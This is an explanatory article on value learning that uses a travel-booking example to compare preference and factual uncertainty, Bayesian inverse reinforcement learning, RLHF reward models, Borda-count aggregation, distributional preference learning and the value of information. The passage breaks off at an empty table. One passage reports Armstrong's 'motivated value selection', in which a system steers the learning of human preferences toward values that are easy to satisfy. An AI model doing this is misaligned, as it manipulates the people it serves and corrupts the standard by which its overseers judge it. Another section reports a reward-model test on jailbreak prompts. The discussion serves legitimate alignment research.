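# Preference uncertainty and factual uncertainty in value learning

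## What a value-learning system is uncertain about

Value learning is an approach to artificial intelligence in which a system infers what people want from evidence, chiefly their choices, and acts on what it has inferred. The alternative is to program the goal in beforehand. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) gives the usual reason for avoiding this, which is that coding values directly into an artificial agent is very hard and a mistake could do serious harm. A learner can in principle correct its mistakes as evidence comes in, but it has to act before it knows what it ought to achieve. It could act on its single best guess about what people want, or it could assign probabilities to several possibilities and take all of them into account.

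### Ada's trip

Comparing these two policies requires some decision theory. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes a person prefers. Only the order of the numbers and the relative size of the gaps between them matter. Multiplying every number by the same positive constant, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change the preferences they represent, just as converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change how warm it is.

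Suppose an assistant has to book a trip for Ada but cannot currently reach her. It can book a fast but expensive flight, a slow but cheap train, or a coach that does fairly well on both speed and cost. The assistant does not know whether Ada cares about speed or cost.

| | Ada cares about speed | Ada cares about cost |
|---|---|---|
| Flight | 10 | 0 |
| Coach | 8 | 8 |
| Train | 2 | 10 |

These numbers contain more information than a ranking would. If Ada cares about speed, the 8 for the coach means that she finds a guaranteed seat on the coach exactly as good as a gamble with a three-in-four chance of the flight and a one-in-four chance of the train, since 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8.

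The assistant will usually have some evidence about Ada, and Bayes's rule is the standard way to use it. The rule makes the probability of a hypothesis after seeing evidence proportional to its earlier probability times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true. If Ada paid extra for an express service last month, and a person who cares about speed is more likely to do that than one who cares about cost, the probability of "speed" goes up. How far it goes up depends on a choice model, an assumed rule for how likely a person with given preferences is to make each choice. The resulting distribution is called the posterior. Suppose the assistant's posterior is 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for cost.

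A system that uses a point estimate keeps only the most probable utility function. Here that function favors speed, so the assistant books the flight. A system that keeps the distribution calculates each option's expected utility. It multiplies the option's utility under each hypothesis by the probability of that hypothesis, then adds up the results.

- Flight: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6
- Coach: 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 8 = 8
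- Train: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2

The assistant books the coach, which has the highest expected value for any probability of "speed" between 0.25 and 0.8, even though it isn't the best option under either hypothesis about Ada. The point estimate gives the same answer as the full sum only when the assistant is already fairly sure which hypothesis is true.

### Where the idea came from

The proposal that a machine should hold a distribution of this sort goes back at least to Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). Dewey criticised reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function, which scores states, actions or answers, is machine learning's counterpart of a utility function. Dewey argued that maximising expected reward does not match human goals, so highly capable agents of this type would often work at cross-purposes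 to people. He instead defined "value learners", agents that can learn and maximise a utility function unknown to them at the start, provided that their designers give them some idea of what counts as evidence about it. *Value Learning*, a reference article on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes his design as one that considers all possible utility functions and weights each by its Bayesian probability. A good deal of the difficulty in value learning lies in specifying what counts as evidence about the utility function.

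Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, later included uncertainty about the objective in a general programme for AI. There, the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. Russell has also noted that although AI researchers accepted in the 1980s that a machine cannot have certain knowledge of the world or of the effects of its actions, most of them went on giving it a definite objective. They did so even for tasks such as recommending medical treatment, where nobody knows at the outset what the particular patient would prefer.

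If preference uncertainty and factual uncertainty are alike, the methods researchers built for one should also work for the other.

### The factual twin

Preference uncertainty, which the assistant has faced so far, means not knowing which utility function to serve. Factual uncertainty means not knowing which state the world is in, while the utility function stays the same. A case of factual uncertainty can have exactly the same numbers as Ada's trip.

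This time the assistant knows Ada's tastes perfectly. It also knows that there will be either a rail strike or fog at the airport on the day, but not both. In a strike, the flight is worth 10 to her, the coach 8 and the train 2, because trains will be slow and infrequent. In fog, the flight is worth 0, because it will not leave, the coach 8 and the train 10. The strike has a probability of 0.6 and the fog 0.4. The expected utilities of the flight, coach and train are 6, 8 and 5.2, as before, so the assistant books the coach.

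In symbols, the assistant who doubts Ada's tastes computes, for each option a,

EU(a) = Σ P(u) × u(a), summing over the possible utility functions u,

and the assistant who doubts the travel conditions computes

EU(a) = Σ P(s) × u(a, s), summing over the possible states s.

The argument for keeping a whole distribution is also old for factual uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a physician, can give her patient drug A, which will partly relieve a skin complaint, or drug B or C. One of B and C is a complete cure and the other is fatal, but she cannot tell which is which. With utilities of 90 for partial relief, 100 for a cure and −100 for death, drug A has an expected utility of 90, while B and C have 0 each. Jill should prescribe A, even though it is the only drug she knows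 is not the best. The coach is the same kind of option in Ada's trip.

A value-learning system can be uncertain about both the facts and a person's preferences. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an agent with two separate belief distributions. The first, B(s | a), gives the probability that action a leads to state s. The second, C(u), gives the probability that u is the true utility function. For example, a chess program could use the rules to predict exactly which position each move produces and still be uncertain which positions are worth having. If the two distributions are independent, the expected utility of an action is the sum of B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s) over every pair of state and utility function. This formula does not distinguish probabilities about a person's wishes from probabilities about the world.

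Preference uncertainty is arguably a kind of factual uncertainty. What Ada wants is a fact about Ada, and the assistant can have the fixed goal of giving her what she wants without knowing what that is. Arbital's *Moral uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work, describes an agent built this way. Its overarching utility function gives eating cake a value of 8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy, and 10 if Kennedy shot Oswald. The agent therefore has a reason to study political history, because who shot whom determines how good cake is. The example is deliberately absurd, but it shows that uncertainty about utilities can take the form of uncertainty about events.

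The LessWrong question *Is there a difference between uncertainty over your utility function and uncertainty over outcomes?* suggests a more ambitious way to translate uncertainty about values into uncertainty about outcomes. An agent that discovers apples are twice as valuable as it had thought could pretend that it had received twice as many apples. Commenters pointed out that apples might turn out to have negative value, and that twice as many apples are not usually twice as good. One reply was that the conversion only needs adjusting, so that if utility goes up with the square root of the number of apples, the agent should imagine four times as many. This works in the example, but only because the adjustment uses a utility function the agent already has.

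Learning can also blur the line between preference uncertainty and factual uncertainty. Machine-learning systems commonly learn a utility function from a person's choices, so *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) does not assume state independence, the condition that an outcome has the same value whatever state the world is in. Without that condition, a learned function may assign the same train seat a utility of 2 in one state and 10 in another, and the utilities may include some of what another modeller would treat as a fact about the world.

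### Where the likeness may fail

Ada's trip and its twin have the same numbers and the same best option, but they may differ in scale, evidence, influence, and whether there is any fact to be uncertain about.

In the strike-and-fog case, both columns come from one utility function, so a 10 in one column is worth as much to Ada as a 10 in the other. The speed and cost columns come from two different functions. Multiplying either function by ten would change the average but not the preferences that function describes.

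Preference uncertainty and factual uncertainty differ in how evidence bears on them. A forecast bears on fog through meteorology, whereas Ada's choices bear on her preferences only through assumptions about how she chooses. She may have chosen the express, for example, because she wrongly believed that it was cheap. Either kind of uncertainty can be impossible to resolve, and the effect on the assistant's behavior is then the same. Arbital gives an example in which the true utility function depends on a fair coin that someone flipped inside a sealed box and then destroyed with explosives. An agent that cannot learn how the coin fell will behave exactly as if it were certain of one utility function, the average of the two candidates. An assistant that could never learn more about Ada would likewise behave as if her utilities were 6, 8 and 5.2, and fog that it could not forecast would have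 the same effect.

The two kinds of uncertainty differ more sharply when the system can influence what it is uncertain about. Booking a flight does not clear the fog, but the assistant's questions, suggestions and earlier bookings may well affect what Ada says she wants, or what she comes to want. Machines can change plenty of ordinary facts too, and that is usually their purpose. But preferences are also the standard for judging the machine's work, so a system might do better by its own measure if it steered the learning towards values that are easy to satisfy. Armstrong calls a problem of this kind "motivated value selection" and works out conditions under which some types of agent face it.

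Finally, the airport either has fog on the day of the trip or does not, but it is much less clear that Ada already has a value in pounds for an hour of her time. She may settle on one only when somebody asks, and her answer might depend on how they ask. A probability of 0.6 for "speed" would then refer to a preference she has not yet formed.

### Three kinds of doubt about value

Discussions of value learning often fail to distinguish three conditions: doubt about what a person wants, doubt about what is right, and a person's own doubt about what she wants. Inconsistent use of the term "moral uncertainty" adds to the confusion. Arbital applies it to any uncertain utility function in an AI system, which would include the assistant's ignorance of Ada's taste in transport. Philosophers use it more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it as uncertainty about fundamental moral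 principles, as opposed to uncertainty about facts that matter morally. The narrower sense is more useful because it separates doubt about what is right from doubt about what a person wants, and a system can have one without the other. The assistant might know for certain that Ada wants the flight and still doubt whether it is right to book it, given the emissions.

An AI system can also be uncertain about morality itself. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* starts from the question of which ethical theory an intelligent agent should follow when neither philosophers nor society at large agree on one. The moral version of a point estimate, which philosophers call My Favorite Theory, is to act on the theory you find most probable and ignore the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who thinks there is a 49 per cent chance that some species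 of animal has moral standing, and who could bring a human being a very slight benefit by doing those animals massive harm. If the most probable theory permits this, My Favorite Theory does too, which seems reckless. The rival policy averages over theories, much as the assistant averages over Ada's possible tastes, but it requires comparing the stakes in one theory with the stakes in another.

In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, the philosopher Sepielli uses "moral uncertaintism" for the view that people should treat moral doubt more or less as they treat factual doubt. He says the serious worries about it include that problem of comparison, whether moral propositions can have intermediate probabilities at all, and the doubt a person may have about how to act when in doubt. Some philosophers reject the view outright, holding that what people ought to do depends on the true moral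 principles and on their beliefs about everything else, but not on their beliefs about the principles. This argument doesn't count against the assistant. What Ada wants is a matter of psychology, which falls under "everything else", so a philosopher of this school can consistently tell the assistant to average over her tastes.

Ada's own doubt is different again, and it can be about facts or about her values. If she has never taken a long coach journey, she may be unsure how she would bear it. That is factual uncertainty, and one trip would largely settle it. Or she may know exactly what each journey is like and still be unable to decide how much the saved hours matter. Standard decision theory mostly leaves out this second kind of doubt because it takes an agent's values as settled. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) starts from the observation that real agents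 are often unsure of their values. Asking Ada may therefore not help the assistant. She will probably answer if pressed, and a system that treats her answer as a report of a settled preference will become more confident than she is.

Ada may also have no doubt about her preferences and simply care about both speed and cost, weighted 60 to 40. Her utilities for the three options are then 6, 8 and 5.2, the same numbers the assistant got by averaging over its uncertainty about what she wants. In either case, the assistant should book the coach if it has to book now. If it can ask her first, a truthful answer will confirm the coach if 60 and 40 are her weights, but will change the choice to the flight or the train if they are the assistant's probabilities.

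## How a system infers a distribution over preferences

In the example of Ada's trip, the probability of 0.6 for "speed" was given. A real system has to infer it from her past choices. This requires a set of candidate utility functions, a prior probability for each, and a choice model that connects utilities to behaviour.

### From one choice to a posterior

Take the two columns of Ada's table as the candidates and give each a prior of 0.5. Suppose the assistant then learns that Ada once had to choose between the flight and the train, and took the flight. If people always took the option they valued more, this would prove that she cares about speed. But people misread timetables and click the wrong button, so the usual choice model makes better options more likely without making them certain. The probability that a person picks option a is

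P(a) = exp(β × u(a)) / Σ exp(β × u(b)), summing over the options b on offer.

The number β (beta) sets how closely choices follow utilities. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the probability of the best option approaches 1. With only two options, the formula depends on the gap between them:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (u(a) − u(b)))).

Let β be 0.1. If Ada cares about speed, the flight is worth 8 more to her than the train, and she picks it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)) = 0.69. If she cares about cost, the flight is worth 10 less, and the probability is 1 / (1 + exp(1)) = 0.27. Bayes's rule then gives

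P(speed | she took the flight) = (0.5 × 0.69) / (0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.27) ≈ 0.72.

With this posterior, the flight has an expected utility of 7.2, the coach 8 and the train 4.2, so the assistant still books the coach. A second choice of the same kind would raise the probability of "speed" to 0.87 and the flight's expected utility to 8.7, above the coach's. The posterior depends on β as much as on the evidence. At β = 1, Ada's first choice alone would raise the probability of "speed" above 0.999.

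*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) notes that economists and psychologists call the formula the Luce-Shepard choice rule. In machine learning it is called "Boltzmann-rational" and, for choices between two options, "Bradley-Terry". Adding a constant to all of Ada's utilities doesn't change the probabilities, but multiplying the utilities by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten. The system therefore can't tell from choices alone whether a person has strong preferences and chooses carelessly or has mild preferences and chooses carefully. Somebody has to fix either β or the scale of the utilities. Whether the formula describes people well enough is a separate problem.

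### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Ada's case has two candidates and a single decision. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) applies the same inference to behaviour over many steps. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an agent's behaviour and a model of its environment, and looks for the reward function the agent is pursuing. Earlier algorithms returned one reward function, but Ramachandran and Amir objected that behaviour rarely contains enough information to identify just one. In their example, an agent keeps taking an action that leads by chance to one of three states, and a high reward at any of the three would explain the choice.

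Their choice model replaces the utility of an option with Q*(s, a, R), the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible under reward function R. A parameter α does the work of β. They assume that the person they observe (the "expert") follows a fixed policy, so the probabilities of the separate actions multiply, and the posterior is

P(R | observations) ∝ exp(α × Σ Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ, R)) × P(R).

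The prior P(R) encodes what the designer knows beforehand. If most states probably don't matter, a prior concentrated around zero makes sense. For a planning task, where a few states are goals and the rest are steps on the way, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior with one peak at low rewards and another at high ones. For adventure games, they built a prior in which neighbouring states tend to have related rewards.

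No one can write down this posterior exactly for a realistic problem, so their algorithm samples from it. It takes a random walk through the space of reward functions, and accepts or rejects each step based on the ratio of the new function's posterior probability to the old one's. In the long run, it visits each region roughly in proportion to that region's posterior probability. Because the algorithm uses only the ratio, it doesn't have to add up probabilities over all possible reward functions.

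Ramachandran and Amir also proved that if the system must choose a policy now, the one with the smallest expected loss is the best policy for the mean of the posterior, which the system can estimate from the samples. The most probable reward function is a poorer summary, because the posterior usually has several peaks. In simulated environments of 10 to 1,000 states, their method recovered rewards more accurately than the leading earlier algorithm and produced better policies. However, the "experts" in these tests were programs that acted almost optimally, and learning from human behaviour would be harder.

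The method also works with live human answers when the candidates are few. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) gave a simulated car a set of possible driving preferences, which differed in lane, speed, acceleration and following distance. The system could ask a person which of two manoeuvres was better. It multiplied the probability of each preference by the probability of the answer under that preference, then chose the action with the highest expected value. Myers and colleagues set β by hand to fit the scale of the rewards and how accurately they expected people to answer.

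### What a reward model keeps

No one can list the candidate utility functions for everything a chatbot might say, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a network called a reward model learns from these comparisons to score each answer, and developers then train the language model to give answers that score highly. The reward model normally uses the Bradley-Terry form of the noisy-choice formula, with β fixed at 1. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

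A point estimate keeps the choice model from the Bayesian procedure but replaces the posterior with a single best-fitting function. After Ada's one choice of the flight, it would select "speed" and keep no record that "cost" still had a probability of 0.28.

The gap between two answers' scores translates into a probability that a person prefers one to the other, and equal scores mean that either preference is equally likely. Scores can be equal for different reasons. Everybody may find the answers equally good, half the annotators may strongly prefer one and half the other, or the network may not have been trained on anything similar to either. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that report their uncertainty, notes that some researchers use the score gap to measure uncertainty about people's preference without modelling uncertainty about the reward itself. Developers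 lose more information when they reduce several annotators' votes to a majority label. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) gives the example of preference strengths of 0.51 and 0.99, which become the same label.

### Practical substitutes for a posterior

The most common way to recover some of the lost uncertainty is to train an ensemble of reward models that differ only in their random starting points, or sometimes also in which part of the data they see. The models tend to give similar scores where the data strongly constrain the answer, and different scores elsewhere. The developer uses the average of their scores as the overall score and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. To save computing, many researchers instead train one large network with several small output networks, or "heads". *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports wide variation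 in the scores from identically configured reward models on open-source data. An ensemble only roughly approximates a posterior, since nothing guarantees that its members appear in proportion to their posterior probability.

The Laplace approximation needs only one trained model. It starts from the best-fitting weights and measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the weights move away from them. It then approximates the posterior with a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), which is narrow if the fit worsens quickly and wide if many other weights fit nearly as well. The calculation is usually intractable for a whole language model, so *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies it to a final head of about 512 parameters and leaves the rest of the network fixed. This takes little compute and requires no change to the original training.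 However, a bell curve has only one peak. If it is centred on Ada caring about speed, it allows for her caring somewhat more or less about speed, but not for her caring about cost instead.

A mean-and-variance model outputs a typical score and a spread around it for each answer. An ensemble also provides a score and a spread, but *RewardUQ* classes the two spreads differently. The variance output measures aleatoric uncertainty, which is variation in the judgments themselves and remains however much data the developer collects. Ensembles and the Laplace approximation measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data. *RewardUQ* found that the model's size and starting point made the most difference to how well these epistemic methods work.

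### Ignorance and disagreement

Suppose a travel company has thousands of customers, of whom 60 per cent care about speed and 40 per cent about cost. When a new customer arrives, the company should give "speed" a probability of 0.6. That number reflects the company's uncertainty about one person, and her choices will change it. If the prior were even, seeing her choose the flight over the train five times would raise the probability of "speed" to 0.99. A bigger survey would measure the 60–40 split among all customers more precisely but wouldn't remove it, because the customers want different things.

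The distinction matters because the remedies differ. The company can reduce its ignorance by asking another question, but if it has to run one service for everyone, asking more questions won't settle how much each person's wishes should count. If a system reports a single "uncertainty" for both conditions, its operators can't tell which remedy applies. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) represents the two separately within one model. It uses a random variable in the representation of each answer for ambiguity in people's preferences, and random weights in the last layer for the model's own uncertainty.

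An ordinary reward model does not infer a distribution over preferences. If 60 per cent of customers choose the flight over the train, it scores the flight about 0.4 higher. It would do the same if every customer had the same slight preference for the flight and chose it 60 per cent of the time.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens to the disagreement when a reward model pools everyone's comparisons. They use "hidden context" to mean any information that affects people's feedback but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity, which of several instructions the annotator was following, circumstances that the annotator could see and the system could not, and lapses of judgment.

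They considered a learner with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of options, and asked what order its scores would put the options in. The answer is the order of their Borda counts, after a well-known voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average probability that it wins a comparison:

BC(a) = (1/n) × Σ P(a preferred to b), summing over all n options b, with a tie counting as one half.

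If we assume for now that the travel company's customers never make mistakes, those who care about speed rank the flight above the coach and the coach above the train, and those who care about cost rank them in reverse.

| | Average utility | Wins against flight | Wins against coach | Wins against train | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 6 | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Coach | 8 | 0.4 | – | 0.6 | 0.50 |
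| Train | 5.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | – | 0.43 |

The coach has the highest average utility, but a reward model trained on these customers' comparisons would rank the flight first, however many comparisons it had. The comparisons record which option each customer prefers, but not how strongly. The cost-minded customers gain 8 in utility by taking the coach instead of the flight, while the speed-minded lose only 2. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) constructs a similar case, in which the option with the highest total utility is never the best for any single query and the Borda count does not select it.

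Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of them come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This helps most users slightly but seriously harms the minority who need the money.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the Borda order matches the order of average utilities when hidden context adds the same kind of random noise, independently, to every option. Mistakes in people's choices can also help the two orders agree. If the travel company's customers chose by the noisy-choice formula with β = 0.1, the coach would have the highest Borda count, at 0.54 against 0.49 for the flight. People make more mistakes when they care less, so the mistake rate carries some information about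 how strongly they prefer one option to another.

The problem can also arise when a majority prefers the better option. In another of their examples, 60 per cent of people value option a at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90 per cent value option b at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everybody values option c at 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in every pairing a majority prefers the option with the higher average. Yet b gets a Borda count of 0.60 and a only 0.57, because b beats c by 90 per cent to 10, while a beats each of the others by only 60 to 40. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count can reject an option that beats every other one head to head, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that RLHF inherits this defect.

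A better algorithm would not solve the problem in general. Let a be worth 0 to everyone, and let b be worth 3 to half the population and −1 to the other half. The average value of b is 1, so b is better. Now change b's values to 1 and −3. Its average falls to −1, so a is better. Half the population chooses b in both cases, so an algorithm given only the comparisons must give the same answer in both, and it will be wrong in one of them.

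The Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. Honest comparisons from the travel company's customers put the flight first, which is worth 0 to the cost-minded minority. If that minority falsely claims to prefer the coach to the train, the coach beats the train every time, its Borda count rises to 0.63, and it overtakes the flight. The minority then gets an option worth 8 to it. Siththaranjan and colleagues take this point from voting theory and did not observe annotators misreporting their preferences. The incentive is probably weak for a paid annotator who will never use the product, and stronger for customers whose feedback shapes a service they rely on.

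### Distributional preference learning

Their remedy, distributional preference learning (DPL), has the reward model output a whole distribution of utilities for each answer. The distribution is meant to show how the answer's value varies as the hidden context varies. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and makes the probability that a beats b equal to

Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²)),

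where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The other, categorical version divides the range of utilities into ten evenly spaced values and outputs a probability for each, so it can represent an answer that some people love and others hate. Both train on ordinary comparisons, and nobody needs to record who made each one or why. DPL measures disagreement and not ignorance: even with unlimited data its distributions need not narrow to a point.

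The first test was artificial, with numbers between 0 and 1 as the options. An option below 0.8 was worth its own value to everybody. An option of 0.8 or more was worth either twice its value or nothing, with equal chances, so its average worth still equalled its value. The ordinary learner's scores peaked just below 0.8 and then dropped, as expected from the Borda result, while DPL gave a high variance for the options above 0.8.

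For the second test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open language model, on a public set of comparisons collected by Anthropic. Annotators had judged some pairs of answers by which was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. The prompts in the two halves differed enough for a model to infer the criterion, so the researchers hid it by having GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then took 187 pairs of chatbot answers to "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Each pair had one safe and one harmful answer, and the researchers counted how often each reward model scored the harmful one higher.

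| Reward model | Criterion in training data | Scores harmful answer higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, cautious ranking | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, cautious ranking | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

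The cautious ranking orders answers by the 0.01 quantile of their distributions, a value near the bottom of the range, instead of by the average. A harmful answer to a jailbreak scores well for helpfulness and badly for harmlessness, so its distribution is wide and its lower end is poor. The gain came entirely from this ranking method, since both DPL models did worse than the standard model when they ranked answers by the average. The cautious versions also lost about two percentage points of accuracy on helpfulness. The test measured how reward models scored existing answers, not how a chatbot trained on those scores would behave.

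DPL also detected the mixture of criteria. The researchers calculated r², the share of the variation in utility that the visible features of an answer account for. For the mean-and-variance model, it was 0.89 on helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 on harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 on the two together. For the categorical model, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The same value, 0.53, came from mixed labels in one model and harmlessness labels alone in the other, so r² is useful for comparing datasets under one model, but a given value has no fixed meaning. In *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk on the work, Hadfield-Menell (2023) described detection as the main use, with high variance as a sign that developers should look at their data more carefully and try to record more of the missing context.

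### Pooled preferences in later work

The Borda result has become a standard starting point. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026), for example, uses it as a lemma to work out what a reward model can learn from a crowd whose members want different things. The model can reliably learn the preferences that all members share. If everyone prefers one option to another, the first beats everything that the second beats, so its Borda count must be higher.

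*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) identified a gap in DPL by proving that comparisons alone cannot determine the numbers in a mean-and-variance model. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the probability of every comparison unchanged. The order of the quantiles doesn't change either, so the cautious ranking stays the same, but the size of a variance means little by itself, and developers can't compare it between models. To fix the scale, Fang and colleagues add two labels, which record whether an answer clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. If 84 per cent of judgments put an answer above a bar at 0 and 50 per cent put it above a bar at 1, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation 1. They report better results than rival methods on four datasets with divided votes. However, they derived the labels from the scores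 of other reward models and of language-model judges, so any bias in those scores could carry over.

*Hidden Consensus* (2026) raises the more basic objection that disagreement between annotators often means several answers are acceptable, and that a method that accounts for diversity can still select one of them as the target. The objection applies to DPL with a cautious ranking, which models the disagreement in detail and then puts all the answers in a single order.

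A developer can avoid some of this by using more than one reward function for the population. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) assumes a population of human types, each with its own reward function, and trains a model to infer a new person's function from a few of her choices. The mix of types in the population then serves as the prior for each person. If Ada is a new customer of the travel company, the assistant starts with a probability of 0.6 for "speed" instead of 0.5. Her one choice of the flight over the train raises that to 0.79, but the coach still scores higher, at 8 to 7.9.

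## When the distribution changes what the system does

After Ada chooses the flight over the train once, "speed" has a probability of 0.72. A system that keeps only the most probable hypothesis then books the flight, while one that keeps the distribution books the coach. But the assistant would still book the coach if the designer deleted the distribution and left only the averages of 7.2 for the flight, 8 for the coach and 4.24 for the train. It would then have a single utility function and no uncertainty about it.

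### The collapse to the mean

Those three averages make up the mean utility function, written ū, where ū(s) = Σ P(u) × u(s). If action a leads to state s with probability P(s | a), whichever utility function is the true one, then the action's expected utility is

Suppose a system is uncertain which utility function u is correct, and the probability of each outcome s given an action a doesn't depend on u. The action's expected utility is then Σ P(u) × Σ P(s | a) × u(s) = Σ P(s | a) × Σ P(u) × u(s) = Σ P(s | a) × ū(s), where ū(s) is the average of u(s) weighted by P(u). The distribution over utility functions therefore affects the action's expected utility only through this average.

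The middle step only changes the order of the sums, which the linearity of expectation allows. Every action gets the same score under the distribution as under ū, so a system that can never update the distribution acts as if it had ū as its one fixed utility function.

The same holds for long sequences of actions, as Ramachandran and Amir proved, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) generalises their result. It trains a network on tasks with known rewards to predict the reward from a person's behaviour. Under some technical conditions, and with enough data, the network's output approaches the posterior mean, and the policy that maximises this output does as well as any policy could on the same evidence. So a system can act on one utility function without losing anything, provided that the function is the posterior mean. The agent in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) infers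 a distribution over rewards before deployment, then uses the average as its fixed reward function while still reasoning about which state its environment is in.

The proof requires that what happens does not depend on which utility function is true. *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (Houlding, 2008), a thesis on people who are unsure of their own preferences, gives an example where it does. One shop sells only chocolate cake. Another sells either carrot cake or sponge, and its owner is good at guessing which his customers will prefer that day. Suppose a customer is equally likely to prefer either, and gets 10 from the one she prefers, 0 from the other and 7 from chocolate. Carrot and sponge each have a mean utility of 5, so she would choose the chocolate shop if she used the mean utility function over cakes. But if the owner always guesses right, she would get 10 at the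 other shop. The averaging has to cover the whole visit, including the link between her preference and which cake is on sale.

### What Ada's answer is worth

Now suppose the assistant can reach Ada, but interrupting her reduces the payoff by 1. If she answers truthfully, it will book the flight or the train and get 10 either way. It therefore expects 10 − 1 = 9 from asking and 8 from booking the coach at once, so it asks.

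An assistant with the mean function fixed has no reason to ask Ada. Nothing she says can change its three numbers, so it would book the coach anyway and end up with 7. The assistant with a point estimate doesn't ask either, because it already takes the flight to be worth 10.

Decision theorists call the difference the value of information. For evidence e that the system might receive, it is

Σ P(e) × maxₐ E[u(a) | e] − maxₐ E[u(a)],

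the expected utility of the best choice after seeing the evidence, minus that of the best choice without it. For Ada's answer this is 10 − 8 = 2, so the assistant should ask at any cost below 2. The value is never negative before costs, since the system can always ignore what it hears.

A system can also learn by acting. In another of Houlding's examples, a woman buys fruit for three lunches. An apple is worth 1 to her. She has never eaten a banana, and thinks it will be worth 1.5 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6, an average of 0.9. For a single lunch she should buy the apple. Over three lunches, if eating one banana would show her its true value, she should try it first. She expects 0.9 that day and 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.2 on each of the other two, a total of 3.3, against 3 for apples throughout. If one taste indicated the correct value only 70 per cent of the time, Houlding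 calculates that the information would be worth 0.1005, which raises the value of the first banana to 1.0005, barely above the apple. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, describe such exploration as an investment whose return is information. Exploring earlier means the information can improve more later decisions.

Greater uncertainty about preferences can raise or lower the value of information to a system. Houlding shows this using two variants of a problem in which a perfect forecast tells a person which of two rewards each of her options will bring. In one variant, she values one reward at 1 and the other at 0. If she knows which is which, the forecast is worth 0.5 to her. If she thinks each reward is equally likely to be the one she values, the forecast is worth nothing, because she wouldn't know which reward to aim for. In the other variant, she either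 values both rewards at 1 or values them at 0 and 2, and the forecast is worth 1 − p, where p is the probability that she values them equally. As p rises from 0.5 to 1, she becomes more certain of her preferences, and the forecast loses its value because she is becoming certain that the choice doesn't matter.

### Uncertainty and expected learning

Many people expect a system that is unsure of its utility function to act conservatively until it knows more. michaelcohen (2023), in *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that this intuition is really about something else. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is highest when all the possibilities are equally probable. But however high its entropy, a system that expects no future observation to change its beliefs will simply act on the mean utility function. He suggests replacing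 uncertainty with expected information gain:

E[KL(posterior at time t + m ‖ posterior at time t)].

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. The formula averages it over everything the system might observe in the next m steps. The result roughly measures how poorly the system expects its present beliefs to match its future ones.

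If someone flips a coin in a sealed box and then destroys the coin, the entropy of the result is one bit, the maximum for a question with two answers, but the expected divergence is zero. Arbital concludes from this example that doubt about values functions as doubt only if some conceivable observation could settle it.

Expected divergence is a better guide than entropy, but it isn't the value of information. Suppose Ada is distracted and answers correctly only some of the time.

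| Chance that Ada's answer is correct | Expected divergence (bits) | Value of the answer |
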